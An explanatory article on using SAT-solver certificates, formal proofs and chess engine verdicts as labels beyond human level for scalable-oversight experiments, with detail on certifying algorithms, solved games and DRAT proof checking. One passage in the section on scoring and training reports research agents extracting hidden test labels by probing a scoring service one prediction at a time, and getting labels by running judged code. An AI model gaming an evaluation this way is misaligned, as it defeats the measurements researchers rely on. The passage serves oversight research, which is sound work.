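# Checkable certificates and trusted engine verdicts as labels beyond human level

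## What a test beyond human level needs from its labels

In machine learning, a label is the answer that a person or program has recorded as correct for a problem. Developers train a model by adjusting it until its answers match the labels, and they use a separate set of labels to score the result. This requires somebody to know the answers, which is already difficult in specialized fields. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) cites error rates as high as 40% among physics PhD holders and students on questions with objectively correct answers.

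A superhuman label is a label for a problem that human experts cannot reliably solve unaided. Some machines can supply such labels. A SAT solver, which decides whether any setting of a logical formula's variables makes it true, can settle formulas that no one could work through by hand. Chess engines such as Stockfish pick better moves than any grandmaster. Unlike the engine, the solver can output evidence along with its answer, and much of the practical difficulty of using superhuman labels comes from that difference.

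### The experiment

Researchers need labels beyond human level to study scalable oversight, which is the problem of how people can train and supervise AI systems that outperform them at a task. In a typical experiment, researchers deliberately limit the supervision by giving a model labels only for easy problems, or labels from a supervisor weaker than the model. They then score the model on problems too hard for that supervisor. They also train another copy of the model on correct labels for the hard problems to show how well the first could have done.

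In easy-to-hard generalization, the labels are good but cover problems only up to a certain difficulty. An early study, *Can You Learn an Algorithm?* (2021), trained neural networks on 9×9 mazes and tested them on 13×13 mazes. It also trained networks on 600,000 chess puzzles with a difficulty rating below 1,385 and tested them on 100,000 puzzles rated above that. In *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks* (2022), networks trained only on 9×9 mazes solved mazes as large as 201×201. Hase and colleagues later gave language models easy questions to learn from, such as third-grade science, and tested them on hard ones. Easy examples usually brought 70% to 100% of the improvement that hard examples would have. In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained a grader on solutions from the three easier levels of a competition mathematics dataset and used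 it to grade attempts at the two hardest. A model that learned from this grader could beat models trained on answers from all five levels.

Later results are less encouraging. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, sorted the questions of six benchmarks into ten bins of rising difficulty, trained on one bin at a time and tested on the rest. Gains shrank as the distance between bins grew, and sometimes the trained model did worse than before training. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) also reports that models trained on easier problems failed to generalize to harder ones. Some of the disagreement probably comes from different definitions of "hard". Kordi and colleagues took difficulty from the recorded answers of thousands of language models, and found that human measures such as school grade barely track it. Hase and colleagues defined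 it mostly by what people find hard to label. The human measure is the one that matters for oversight, because human labels become unavailable when questions are too hard for people, whether or not they are also too hard for models.

Weak-to-strong generalization puts the handicap in the quality of the labels. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, set the pattern at OpenAI with three training runs:

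1. They trained a small model on correct labels and had it label a fresh batch of problems, mistakes included.
2. They trained a much larger model on those flawed labels.
3. They trained the same large model on correct labels, to find its ceiling.

Their measure is performance gap recovered (PGR), the share of the gap between the small model and the ceiling that the large model closes when the small model supervises it. On language benchmarks, GPT-4 with a GPT-2-level supervisor typically recovered about half the gap. It recovered nearly 80% when the researchers added a training term that reinforces the large model's confidence in its own answers. When the task was to predict which chatbot replies people prefer, plain training recovered roughly 10%.

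More recently, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, set a team of research agents built on Anthropic's Claude to work on the same problem. On a dataset of chat preferences, the agents reached a PGR of 0.97, compared with 0.23 for two of the human researchers, who had spent seven days tuning earlier methods. These experiments used small models, though, and when the team tried one of the agents' best ideas on Anthropic's production training systems, the gain was within the noise.

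### What the stand-in leaves untested

Every figure above depends on someone knowing the right answers. In the weak-to-strong design, the small model stands in for the human, the large model stands in for the superhuman system, and the experimenters have the answer key. Burns and colleagues concede in a footnote that there will be no key for tasks humans cannot evaluate. The easy-to-hard studies also use tasks within human reach. The "hard" mathematics problems have published solutions, the chess puzzles' difficulty ratings come from human players who attempted them, and a person could solve a 201×201 maze given enough time.

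This would matter little if methods behaved the same above human level as below it, but Burns and colleagues give two reasons to think they may not. The first is that their large models had read an enormous amount of human text, which very likely included simple science questions like those in the tests, and did include chess games by players rated 1,800 or higher. When such a model outperforms its weak supervisor, it may be drawing on something people had already written down, and no such text exists for a problem no human has solved. The second is that a model trained on human writing will probably be very good at predicting what a human supervisor would say, including the errors, but its training has not prepared it to mimic a small language model. Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors in their experiments, but the supervisors were small language models, so this result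 may not hold for human supervisors.

Jan Leike, a co-author of the paper, admits in *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight* that applying the method to tasks without known answers is partly a "leap of faith on generalization". *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) breaks that leap into three assumptions. If a model trains on a substitute task in the hope that it will do well on the real one, scores on the substitute must track performance on the real task, they must keep tracking it once the model moves from training to use, and the performance itself must hold up after the move.

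With a source of superhuman labels, an experimenter can test how well a model trained on human-level labels does on problems beyond human ability. Previous experiments had to extrapolate to that level. First, people or a model of roughly human ability label every formula they can settle. The experimenter then trains a stronger model on those labels, tests it on formulas that only a solver can settle, and counts how many it gets right.

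Machines supply reliable superhuman answers in logic, parts of mathematics and board games, but not for the questions that worry oversight researchers most, such as whether a million lines of AI-written code are safe to run. This is a serious limitation, because a method that works beyond human level on formulas might still fail on code review. The experimenter no longer has to extrapolate from easier problems to harder ones, but has to extrapolate from one subject to another. That seems a good trade, because failure on the formulas would be a strong warning that nobody could have got from the stand-in.

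Some errors can be found without labels. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* proposes looking for answers that contradict one another, as when a chess engine gives opposing valuations to what is in effect the same position. A contradiction proves that at least one of the answers is wrong, but finding none proves very little, since a model can be consistently wrong. These checks therefore cannot replace labels when the experimenter needs to know how often a model is right.

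### Scoring with a label and training on it

The damage a wrong label does depends on whether it is used for scoring or training. In scoring, it takes a point from a right answer or gives one to a wrong answer, but the model doesn't change, and whoever finds the mistake can correct the label and recompute the score. In training, a wrong label also trains the model toward the error, and correcting it later means training again.

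A model is more likely to copy errors in its labels when those errors are easy to learn. Burns and colleagues point out that with unlimited data, a student that simply fits its supervisor's labels should end up copying the supervisor perfectly, which means a PGR of zero. Their students moved in that direction. When the gap between supervisor and student was large, the student's accuracy on the true answers often rose and then fell, well before it had gone through the training data once. On the language benchmarks, stopping at the best moment would have given a PGR 15 percentage points higher than training to the end. Errors that repeat in the same way do more harm than random ones, which have no pattern to learn, and a bug in a solver or a blind spot in an engine could well produce such repeated errors.

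In one chess study, the answer key itself was sometimes at fault. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) trained language models on puzzle moves proposed by a weak model, keeping only those that a learned filter rated as trustworthy. According to the key, 4.73% of the kept moves were wrong. But Stockfish rated many of these moves stronger than the key's own, and the paper reports that 66.1% led to a winning mate. Some of the filter's apparent errors were therefore errors in the key. When the researchers put the key's moves back in and retrained, all four student models got slightly worse, by between 0.1 and 1.8 percentage points, though a drop of 0.1 points could easily be chance.

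*Datasets for Studying Generalization from Easy to Hard Examples* (Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues, 2021) describes how the chess server Lichess, the source of the puzzles and their answer key, also used Stockfish to compile them. The engine's later analysis therefore contradicted answers that rested on its own earlier analysis. Where a line ends in checkmate, anyone can check the answer by playing it out. Elsewhere, neither analysis comes with evidence that would settle which is right. The mazes in the same dataset collection avoid this problem because the generator builds each one with exactly one path from start to finish, and an exact search finds it.

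A good test score gives little evidence about the quality of the training labels. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, calls for separate evidence on the model's ability and on the fidelity of the feedback that trained it. It is also hard to keep the test labels separate from the training labels. Wen and colleagues hid the test labels behind a scoring service that returned only a PGR, but their agents recovered labels by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. On programming problems, the agents got labels by running the code being judged, without using the weak or the strong model. Anyone who uses a solver as a label source should expect the same problem, because if the model under test can run the solver, the experiment no longer measures what the model learned from its supervision.

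### Certificates and verdicts on a Sudoku

Suppose a program reads a Sudoku puzzle and returns a completely filled grid. We can confirm that the puzzle has a solution without knowing how the program found it, by checking that every row, column and 3×3 box contains each digit from 1 to 9 once and that the printed clues are still in place. The filled grid is a certificate, which is evidence output with an answer that lets a separate program confirm the answer without trusting its source. This separate program, called the checker, reads the problem, the answer and the certificate, then accepts or rejects.

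Now suppose the program returns only the sentence "this puzzle has no solution". It gives no evidence to check, so anyone who accepts the answer is relying on the program's good record. Such an answer is a black-box verdict, and a chess engine's choice of best move is usually one as well.

A certificate can also show that there is no solution, but it has to take another form. In the simplest case, the row, column and box of some empty cell already contain all nine digits between them, so no digit can go there. The certificate then lists the cell and, for each digit, a clue that rules it out, and the checker looks up those nine clues.

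A checker is sound if it never accepts a false claim. One whose programmer forgot about the boxes would be unsound, since it would accept grids that obey only the row and column rules. A checker is complete if it can accept a proof of every true claim in its scope. The blocked-cell checker is incomplete. For example, a puzzle with no blocked cells has no solution if two empty cells in the same row can each hold only a 7, but a blocked-cell certificate can't show this. A richer format would let the certificate split into cases (if this cell is a 4, a contradiction follows; if it is a 7, another does) until each case ends in a blocked cell or a visible clash. This format covers every unsolvable puzzle, but its certificates can grow very long. In an experiment, an unsound checker puts wrong labels into the data, while an incomplete one leaves some problems unlabeled, and those are unlikely to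 be a random sample.

Even with a sound checker, an accepted answer is only as reliable as the trusted base, which is everything that must work correctly for the answer to be true: the checker, its compiler, the processor it runs on, and the problem statement. If someone typed an 8 where the newspaper printed a 3, the checker may correctly accept a proof that the puzzle has no solution, but the proof will be about the wrong puzzle. The program that solved the puzzle is outside the trusted base, so it can have bugs or even guess. With a black-box verdict, that entire program must be trusted too.

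### Certifying algorithms

Computer scientists developed this way of trusting programs long before anyone wanted labels for AI experiments. In *Certifying Algorithms*, McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues (2010) call an algorithm certifying if it produces a certificate with every output. An ordinary program takes an input *x* and returns an answer *y*, and the user cannot tell whether *y* is right. A certifying program also returns a certificate, or witness, *w*, and a checker examines *x*, *y* and *w*.

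Their first example is close to the Sudoku. The task is to decide whether one can color the points of a network red and green so that every line joins a red point to a green one. If such a coloring exists, it is the witness. If not, the witness is a closed loop with an odd number of lines, because colors cannot alternate all the way around it. The user has to understand that an odd loop rules out a coloring, but does not have to know the converse theorem, that every network without a coloring contains such a loop. The programmer needs that theorem to guarantee that the program can always find a witness.

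A certificate supports the claim "this answer is correct", which is enough for a label. Testing and formal verification aim at the broader claim "this program is correct". Testing covers only the inputs tried and requires known answers, which are scarce when the program exists to find them. Verifying a large solver line by line is usually infeasible. Bjørner, Heule and colleagues add in *Certifying Algorithms for Automated Reasoning*, the report of a 2025 seminar, that the narrower claim is in some ways stronger. A formally verified checker catches a wrong answer even if a faulty compiler or a hardware failure during the run caused it, which a proof about the solver's code would miss. If the checker rejects a certificate, the experimenter has no label, because the answer may be wrong or it may be right and only the certificate damaged.

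The use of certificates spread after an error was discovered in LEDA, a library of algorithms maintained by Mehlhorn and Näher. The error was in the library's test for whether a network can be drawn flat without crossing lines, and according to the Max Planck Institute for Informatics' *How to Trust the Output of Your Program*, it was found only after years of intensive use. Mehlhorn and Näher then made certificates a design principle of the library. McConnell and colleagues count more than a hundred certifying algorithms, and prove that in principle any deterministic program can have a weak form of certificate without becoming much slower. This result has limited practical use because the construction needs a formal proof that the program is correct, which is usually unavailable.

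A certificate format must be rich enough for a sophisticated solver to record its reasoning briefly, but plain enough to keep the checker simple. Bjørner and colleagues describe the conflict between these requirements as central to the subject. For SAT solvers, the DRAT proof has become the standard compromise, and researchers have built formally verified checkers for it. Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a program can check, covers a much wider range of statements, but its checker is more elaborate. Researchers still disagree about what a good certificate would look like for several other kinds of solver, including those that claim to have found the best possible schedule or route.

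## Choosing a source: which answers can come with a certificate

Whether an answer can come with a certificate depends more on the question than on the program that answers it. A SAT solver can show that a formula is satisfiable with a short list of variable values, but to show that a formula is unsatisfiable it may need a proof many times longer than the formula. A chess engine can lay out a forced mate in three for anyone to check, but it has no such evidence for an estimate that White is slightly better in an ordinary middlegame.

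### Why "no" costs more than "yes"

NP is the class of yes-or-no questions in which every "yes" has a short certificate that a program can check quickly. "Short" and "quickly" mean that the certificate's size and the checking time grow no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The standard example is satisfiability, which asks whether a formula's variables can each be set to true or false so that every part of the formula is true. The certificate is one such assignment, and the checker goes through the formula once to confirm that it works.

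A "no" is a claim about every possible assignment, and a formula with 300 variables has more assignments than the observable universe has atoms. A proof can rule out an enormous number of them at once with a single derived fact, and many unsatisfiable formulas that people care about have proofs of manageable length. But nobody has found a kind of certificate that stays short for every unsatisfiable formula. Most complexity theorists doubt that one exists, though nobody has proved that it doesn't.

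CRIL's *PB'25 competition* is the results site of a 2025 contest for pseudo-Boolean solvers, which handle inequalities over true-or-false variables. When a solver reported a solution, the organizers ran a program that tested it against every constraint. When a solver reported that no solution existed, they checked only that no rival had found one, and they warn that such an answer is "not reliable". They give the same warning about claims to have found the best solution. An experimenter who took labels from these results would have certificates for reported solutions, but black-box verdicts for claims that no solution exists or that a solution is the best.

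In formal mathematics, a proof can certify either "yes" or "no", since refuting a statement means proving its negation. But there is no computable bound on the length of a statement's shortest proof in terms of the statement's length, and some statements have neither a proof nor a refutation. If a search finds nothing, the experimenter cannot tell whether a longer search would succeed, and the statement stays unlabeled.

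Games are harder still. "White can force mate" means that White can reach mate however Black replies at each move. One line of play doesn't prove this, because Black could have replied differently, so the certificate must include White's answer to every reply. If Black has four replies each time, the certificate must cover up to 4 positions after one exchange, 16 after two and about a million after ten.

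Theorists study this growth by letting the board be any size, since a game on a fixed board is finite. Chess, checkers and Go (under Japanese rules) then become EXPTIME-complete, meaning they are among the hardest problems that a computer can solve in exponential time. No fast method can therefore exist for them. Short certificates are still theoretically possible, but they would make NP equal to EXPTIME, which would astonish most of the field. These results explain why certificates for games tend to get so large, though they don't determine the size of a certificate on the ordinary 8×8 board.

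### Optimization and SMT solvers

The claim that a solver has found the best schedule has two parts: the schedule obeys the constraints, and no better schedule does. The first part is a "yes" answer, which is easy to check, and the second is a "no" answer.

Suppose an organizer wants to seat as many of ten guests as possible on nine chairs, and a solver returns a plan that seats nine. To prove that no plan does better, we assume that one seats ten. Each chair holds at most one guest, which gives nine inequalities. Adding them shows that at most nine guests have seats, which contradicts the assumption, so nine is the optimum. VeriPB, a proof system based on this kind of arithmetic, works the same way on real problems. *Certified Branch-and-Bound MaxSAT Solving* (2025) describes how the solver supplies a solution, a constraint requiring a better one is added to the proof, and the solver then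 derives the impossible inequality 0 ≥ 1.

The DRAT format used for SAT solvers is a poor fit for this argument. A DRAT proof consists of clauses, each stating that at least one item on a list is true, such as "guest 1 has chair 1, or guest 1 has chair 2, or ...". Clauses cannot express counts directly. With resolution, the basic method of deriving one clause from others, the shortest proof that the guests outnumber the chairs grows exponentially with the number of chairs. DRAT's additional rules allow much shorter proofs, but the solver must first translate its counting into clauses. *PBLean* (2026) lists parity constraints and the removal of symmetrical cases as other reasoning that inequalities express far more efficiently.

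A richer proof format would help, but it conflicts with the need for a simple checker. In constraint programming, where a single constraint can require, for example, that all values in a set differ, developers tried having solvers write out a reason for each conclusion. Bjørner and colleagues judge the results unsatisfactory because a simple checker could not verify such sophisticated reasons efficiently. A newer approach uses a trusted or formally verified translator to put the whole problem into a simpler language, then repeats the solver's reasoning in that language.

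Another way to ease the conflict is to split the checking between two programs. In *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (2026), a solver writes a compact VeriPB proof that leaves out the details of routine steps. The VeriPB program fills them in, and CakePB, a formally verified checker, then checks the expanded proof against the original formula. CakePB should reject the proof if VeriPB has filled it in wrongly, so VeriPB can stay outside the trusted base. *PBLean* imports the same kind of proof into Lean. Its developers proved once that their checking function is sound, and Lean runs that function as compiled code. This avoids building a Lean proof for every step but adds Lean's compiler to the trusted base.

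The conflict is worst for SMT solvers, which combine logic with theories such as arithmetic. Their proof systems usually have rules for each theory and for combinations of theories. According to Bjørner and colleagues, such systems become so complex that it is hard even to decide whether the rules are consistent. Even so, the solver cvc5 can produce proofs in several complex domains, and other tools can rebuild some of these proofs in Lean. But Erika Ábrahám told the 2025 seminar that a solution for nonlinear arithmetic over the real numbers still seemed completely out of reach.

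Integer programming looks for the best whole-number solution to a set of linear constraints. Standard solvers calculate with rounded numbers and accept solutions that break a constraint by a tiny margin, so a result reported as optimal is not guaranteed to be optimal for the exact problem. Version 10 of the open-source solver SCIP adds an exact mode that can log a checkable proof for most of its exact techniques. Ambros Gleixner and colleagues tested a simplified SCIP with ordinary rounding and found that it made every critical decision correctly in the overwhelming majority of cases. When it erred, the errors typically affected fewer than ten branches of the search. These results are encouraging for anyone who has to use uncertified optima as labels, though error rates on one collection of problems may not carry over to harder ones.

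A solver can produce certificates without becoming slow. In 2024 the main hardware-verification contest required certificates from every entrant in one of its tracks, and the winner still outperformed the previous state of the art.

### Forced mates

The smallest game certificates are only a few lines long. *Chess in Lean 4*, a package in Lean's Reservoir registry, includes a mate in two as a theorem. The proof gives White's queen move and then a rook move. Lean works through Black's replies in between and confirms the checkmate.

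A much larger certificate comes from Los Alamos chess, a variant on a 6×6 board without bishops. In 1956 the mathematician Martin Kruskal played it against the MANIAC I computer, starting without his queen, and won. Sayle's *Los Alamos chess game 2 (after P-K3) is solved* (2024) proves that after Kruskal's first move the computer could have forced mate in 21. The certificate lists 267,410,115 positions with one winning move for each, and takes up 12 gigabytes as plain text. Finding it took several centuries of processor time, but a laptop can check it in about 15 minutes.

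The proof is so much smaller than the search because it needs only one good move for the winner at each turn, while the search may have to try them all. In this game the winner had about 28 moves to choose from and the loser about 4. Looking ahead by one more move for each side can therefore multiply the search by 112, but the proof by only 4. When both sides have equally many moves, Sayle estimates that the proof is about the square root of the size of the search space. That is much smaller, but it still grows exponentially with the number of moves ahead.

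Sayle found most of the proof with a modified version of Fairy-Stockfish, a relative of the Stockfish engine. To save time, the engine takes a shortcut when looking up positions it has already seen, and very occasionally this mixes up two of them. Such an error is harmless in a normal game but can ruin a proof covering trillions of positions. In this proof, separate scripts found and repaired the flaws, and the final check does not depend on the engine.

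The certificate proves that Black can mate within 21 moves, but not that 21 is the minimum. Proving the minimum would require a second tree that contains a defense for White against every attempt to mate sooner.

### Checking a tablebase one position at a time

An endgame tablebase lists the result of every position with a given set of pieces, often with the distance to mate. Programs build it by retrograde analysis, which starts from the checkmates and works backward.

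A checker can test each entry by looking just one move ahead. Suppose the table records the number of single moves, counting both sides, until mate with best play. The rules, which emarzion, in *Formally verified tablebase generator in Coq*, sets out for a general two-player game, come to this:

- A position marked 0 must be checkmate.
- If the winner is to move and the entry is *n*, some move must lead to a win marked *n* − 1, and none to a faster win.
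- If the loser is to move and the entry is *n*, every legal move must lead to a win for the opponent, the slowest of them marked *n* − 1.
- In a draw, either the game is already over (by stalemate, for instance), or the player to move can reach another draw but cannot reach a win.

If every entry passes, the whole table is right. The numbers fall by at least one with each move along a winning line, so the line must end in checkmate. Without the numbers, two positions that lead only to each other could each be marked "won" because the other is. Such loops occur in practice. The University of Sydney's *Page for 1. e3 c5* includes a verifier's report of ten loops still to be resolved in part of a proof for another chess variant.

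Checking one table usually requires others, however, because a capture leads to an ending with fewer pieces and a promotion leads to one with different pieces. Lichess' *Op1* gives the example of king, rook and three pawns against king, rook and pawn, which depends on 175 other eight-piece endings. Considering only promotions to a queen would cut that to 8 but leave some entries wrong.

Errors can spread through these links. Hurd and Haworth, in *Data Assurance in Opaque Computations*, describe a table generator that failed to record some positions in which a player was already checkmated. The mistake affected 7 four-piece tables and 35 five-piece tables, then many six-piece ones, before anyone noticed. They warn that a check confined to a single ending misses errors inherited from others. The check on the widely used Nalimov tables shared 80% of its code with the program that generated them,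 so it could have missed a bug in the shared part. At the time of their paper, however, nobody had found an error in the published tables.

Two projects have used proof assistants, which are programs that check formal proofs. Hurd's *Formal Verification of Chess Endgame Databases* defines the rules of chess, without pawns or castling, in the proof assistant HOL4 and produces verified tables for every such ending with up to four pieces. A typical theorem states that White can force mate within 15 moves of a given position but not within 14. The calculation took about five hours on a desktop computer of the time. Trusting the theorems requires trusting HOL4 and a separate program that represents large sets of positions compactly. emarzion instead used the proof assistant Coq to prove that a table generator is correct, then used the generator to solve a small board game in which three hunters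 try to trap a bear. The method would probably not be feasible for chess endings with more than four pieces.

Unverified tables cover far more positions than verified ones. The partial eight-piece set that Lichess now hosts covers about 500 trillion positions and takes up 63 tebibytes, but that is only 1.3% of all legal eight-piece positions. It gives the distance to a capture, promotion or mate. It ignores castling and the fifty-move rule, under which a player can claim a draw if neither side has captured or moved a pawn for fifty moves. Labels taken from it should include a note that the fifty-move rule was ignored, because a position marked as won could be a draw in tournament play.

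### Solved games

Solving a game "weakly" means finding the result of perfect play from the starting position and a strategy that achieves it. A drawn game needs two strategies, one showing that White can avoid losing and one showing the same for Black. In *Gardner's Minichess Variant is solved* (2013), Mhalla and Prost give both strategies for chess on a 5×5 board, and their proof is small enough for a person to check by hand. They estimate that the game's search space is of the same order of magnitude as that of checkers, so a large game does not always need a large certificate.

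The evidence for other solved games varies in completeness. In Losing Chess, the aim is to lose all one's pieces, and players must capture whenever they can. Watkins's *Losing Chess* shows that White wins by opening with the king's pawn one square forward. The complete proof has 863,301,867 nodes, which compress to 1.3 gigabytes, and relies on 400 megabytes of tablebases. It did not settle whether White still wins under the fifty-move rule. Lichess' *Antichess* presents later computations proving that White does, in fewer than 80 moves.

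Only part of the proof that checkers is a draw is stored on disk. In *Checkers Is Solved*, Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues (2007) report storing about ten million positions from the top of the tree and a database of 39 trillion endgame positions, compressed to 237 gigabytes. Storing everything in between would have taken many tens of terabytes, which they did not have. A user who reaches the end of a stored line has to run the solver again for about two minutes. At that speed, rechecking every line would have taken a single computer decades. The team did verify its results as it went along, and had some of them independently confirmed.

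Othello has less evidence of this kind. Takizawa (2023), in *Othello is Solved*, proves that the game is a draw by combining the values of about 1.5 billion positions, each with 36 empty squares. Anyone can use the published data to confirm that a draw follows from those values. But each value is the output of a modified version of Edax, an Othello program, with no proof tree to support it. Checking the values means repeating searches that visited about 1.5 quintillion positions in all. Takizawa concedes that hardware errors are possible, but considers it extremely unlikely that one would change the result. That is probably right, but it is an argument from reliability, the same kind of argument that supports a black-box verdict.

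### The sources side by side

Every certificate in the table also depends on the hardware that runs the checker and on the problem statement, which for games includes the rules.

| Answer | Exact claim certified | Size of certificate | Cost of checking | What else remains trusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfying assignment | These values make the formula true | One value per variable | One pass through the formula | A very simple checker |
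| Unsatisfiability proof | No values make the formula true | Often manageable; no short form known for all formulas | Grows with the proof | The proof checker |
| Formal proof or refutation | The formal statement, or its negation, follows from the axioms | No general limit | Grows with the proof and any computation inside it | The proof assistant's kernel and the axioms |
| Claimed optimum in integer or constraint programming, with a proof | This solution is allowed and no allowed solution is better | The solution plus a proof that nothing beats it, which can be very long | Low for the solution; grows with the proof for the rest | The proof checker and any translation of the problem |
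| Forced mate with its full tree | One side can force mate from this position within a stated number of moves | One move per position where the winner is to move; 12 GB for Sayle's mate in 21 | About 15 minutes on a laptop for Sayle's proof | The code that generates legal moves and recognizes mate |
| Endgame tablebase | The result, and usually a distance, for every position covered | One entry per position; 63 TiB for the partial eight-piece set | One look at every successor of every position | The code that generates legal moves, and any linked tables left unchecked |
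| Engine's evaluation of a middlegame position | None | None | No check; a rerun shows only whether the engine gives the same answer again | The whole engine |

Chess appears in the last three rows, which differ in how much of the game remains to be played. A proof that a middlegame move is best would have to follow the replies to checkmates, draws or tablebase positions. Such a proof exists because the board is finite, but the tree is far too large for any existing computer. Logic has black-box verdicts too, such as "unsatisfiable" from a solver that logs no proof. The difference between certificates and verdicts is therefore one of degree, and it depends more on the question than on the field.

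An experimenter can sometimes get a certificate by changing the question. "Which move is best here?" usually has no certificate, but "can White force mate in ten?" has one whenever the answer is yes and the tree of moves is small enough to store. But forced mates and endings with few pieces are unusual chess positions, so a model could do well on them and still play an ordinary middlegame badly.

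## Producing and checking a proof of unsatisfiability

When a SAT solver reports that a formula is unsatisfiable, its certificate is a proof that may take up gigabytes. Over the past two decades, researchers have built a chain of programs for checking such proofs. This chain is probably the best-developed way to get a reliable negative answer from unverified software.

### Clauses and unit propagation

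Solvers read formulas in conjunctive normal form (CNF). A literal is a variable or its negation, such as *a* or not *a*. A clause is a list of literals, at least one of which must be true, such as (*a* or not *b*). A CNF formula is a list of clauses that must all be true at once. The empty clause contains no literals, so nothing can make it true, and any formula that includes it is unsatisfiable. A proof of unsatisfiability starts from the given clauses and adds new ones until it reaches the empty clause.

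Most of the checking is unit propagation, a mechanical procedure. A clause with only one literal, called a unit clause, forces that literal to be true. The program can then drop every clause that contains the literal, because those clauses are now true, and cross out the literal's negation wherever it occurs. This may leave another clause with a single literal, which forces another value. The program repeats these steps until nothing changes or until some clause has no literals left, which is a conflict.

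For example, take (*a*), (not *a* or *b*), (not *b* or *c*) and (not *b* or not *c*). The first clause forces *a*, the second then forces *b*, and the last two require both *c* and not *c*. Unit propagation makes only forced assignments, so it is fast, but on most formulas it stops long before it determines whether the formula is satisfiable.

### Why a solver's log is a proof

A modern solver alternates between unit propagation and guessing a variable's value until it finds a solution or meets a conflict. After a conflict, the solver works out which guesses caused it. If they were "*a* is true" and "*c* is false", it adds the clause (not *a* or *c*), which rules out that combination, then takes back some guesses and continues. If the formula is unsatisfiable, the solver eventually meets a conflict that depends on no guesses and learns the empty clause. A solver that writes each learned clause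 to a file has then written a proof, because each clause follows from the original formula and the clauses learned before it.

The checker can confirm a learned clause without a record of the solver's guesses. Heule, Hunt and Wetzler, in *Verifying Refutations with Extended Resolution*, credit Goldberg and Novikov with observing that unit propagation is enough. In this test, called reverse unit propagation (RUP), the checker assumes that the new clause is false, meaning that every literal in it is false, and propagates. If this leads to a conflict, the clause passes. For (not *a* or *c*), the checker assumes that *a* is true and *c* is false, which were the solver's two guesses, and propagation again leads to a conflict. A clause that passes RUP is true in every solution of the formula, so adding it removes no solutions.

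In older proof formats, the solver had to list which clauses it had combined to get each new one. Such proofs were quick to check but could take up dozens of gigabytes, and even a solver's author found it hard to add the logging. RUP requires only small changes to the solver, but the checker has to do more computation.

### A refutation by hand

These four clauses between them rule out every combination of values for *a* and *b*:

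1. (*a* or *b*)
2. (*a* or not *b*)
3. (not *a* or *b*)
4. (not *a* or not *b*)

Unit propagation cannot start here, because every clause has two literals and so none forces an assignment. The empty clause therefore does not yet pass the RUP test, and the proof needs an intermediate step.

That step is the clause (*a*). To test it, we assume not *a*. Clause 1 shrinks to (*b*) and clause 2 shrinks to (not *b*), which is a conflict, so (*a*) passes and becomes clause 5. Next we test the empty clause, which has no literals to assume false, so we only propagate. Clause 5 makes *a* true, so clause 3 shrinks to (*b*) and clause 4 shrinks to (not *b*). This is another conflict, so the empty clause passes and the formula is unsatisfiable.

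In the file format that solvers use, variables are numbers, a minus sign means "not", and a 0 ends each clause. With *a* as 1 and *b* as 2, the whole proof is two lines:

```
1 0
0
```

### Clauses that do not follow

Some of the most effective solving techniques add clauses that do not follow from the formula. Suppose a formula encodes the question of whether the numbers from 1 to 7,825 can be divided into two interchangeable groups under some condition. A solver can halve its work by adding a clause that puts 2,520 in the first group. This clause doesn't follow from the formula, because swapping the groups in any solution that satisfies it gives a solution that doesn't. Adding it is harmless because if there is a solution, there is one with 2,520 in the first group.

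RUP would reject such a step, so the proof format includes a more permissive test, the resolution asymmetric tautology (RAT). Let *C* be the new clause and *l* one of its literals, called the pivot. For every clause *D* in the formula that contains not *l*, the checker joins *C* with the other literals of *D*. If each of these joined clauses passes RUP, then *C* is RAT on *l*, and the checker accepts it.

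A RAT step can never turn a satisfiable formula into an unsatisfiable one. If a solution of the formula before the step makes *C* true, it still works afterward. If it doesn't, every literal in *C* is false, including *l*, and changing *l* to true makes *C* true. This change can only falsify a clause *D* that contains not *l*. For each such *D*, the joined clause passed RUP, so the original solution makes it true. That solution makes all of *C* false, so the true literal must be in the rest of *D*, and *D* stays true when *l* changes. The altered solution therefore satisfies the old clauses and the new one.

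A RAT step may remove some solutions, so the formulas before and after it need not be logically equivalent. But it cannot remove all of them, which is all a proof of unsatisfiability requires. If the original formula had a solution, every later formula in the proof would have one too. The last formula contains the empty clause and has no solution, so the original has none either. A proof with RAT steps would not support a claim about how many solutions a formula has.

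The simplest use of RAT is to introduce a new variable. Start with a formula that contains only (*a* or *b*), and define *x* to mean "*a* and *b*". The definition takes three clauses:

- (*x* or not *a* or not *b*), with pivot *x*. No clause contains not *x*, so there is nothing to test and the clause passes. It would fail RUP, because assuming that *x* is false and that *a* and *b* are true causes no conflict.
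- (not *x* or *a*), with pivot not *x*. The only clause containing *x* is the one just added. Joining the two gives (not *x* or *a* or not *a* or not *b*). Assuming this false makes *a* both false and true, which is an immediate conflict, so the clause passes.
- (not *x* or *b*), with pivot not *x*. The same thing happens with *b* and not *b*.

Before these steps, *x* could take either value, but afterward it must be true exactly when *a* and *b* are both true. Every assignment to *a* and *b* that satisfies (*a* or *b*) is still allowed, but with only one value of *x*.

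New variables can shorten a proof enormously. For the problem of seating ten guests on nine chairs, Heule and his co-authors show how new variables avoid the exponential growth of plain resolution proofs, using an idea from Stephen Cook. If a plan gives every guest a chair, it can be turned into a plan for nine guests on eight chairs by removing guest 10 and chair 9 and moving any other guest who had chair 9 to guest 10's chair. In the proof, new variables describe this second plan. Guest *i* has chair *j* in it if they had that chair before, or if guest 10 had chair *j* and guest *i* had chair 9. Nine such reductions leave one guest and no chairs. The proof's length grows only as a fixed power of the number of guests.

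Solvers also introduce variables to make formulas smaller. *DRAT-trim*, the home page of the standard checking program, gives an example in which adding one new variable allows five clauses to replace six.

### DRAT proofs

DRAT adds deletion to RAT. *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (Heule, Kullmann and Marek, 2016) defines a DRAT proof as a sequence of added and deleted clauses in which every added clause passes the RAT test, until the empty clause passes by unit propagation. Any nonempty clause that passes RUP also counts as RAT, so learned clauses need no separate rule.

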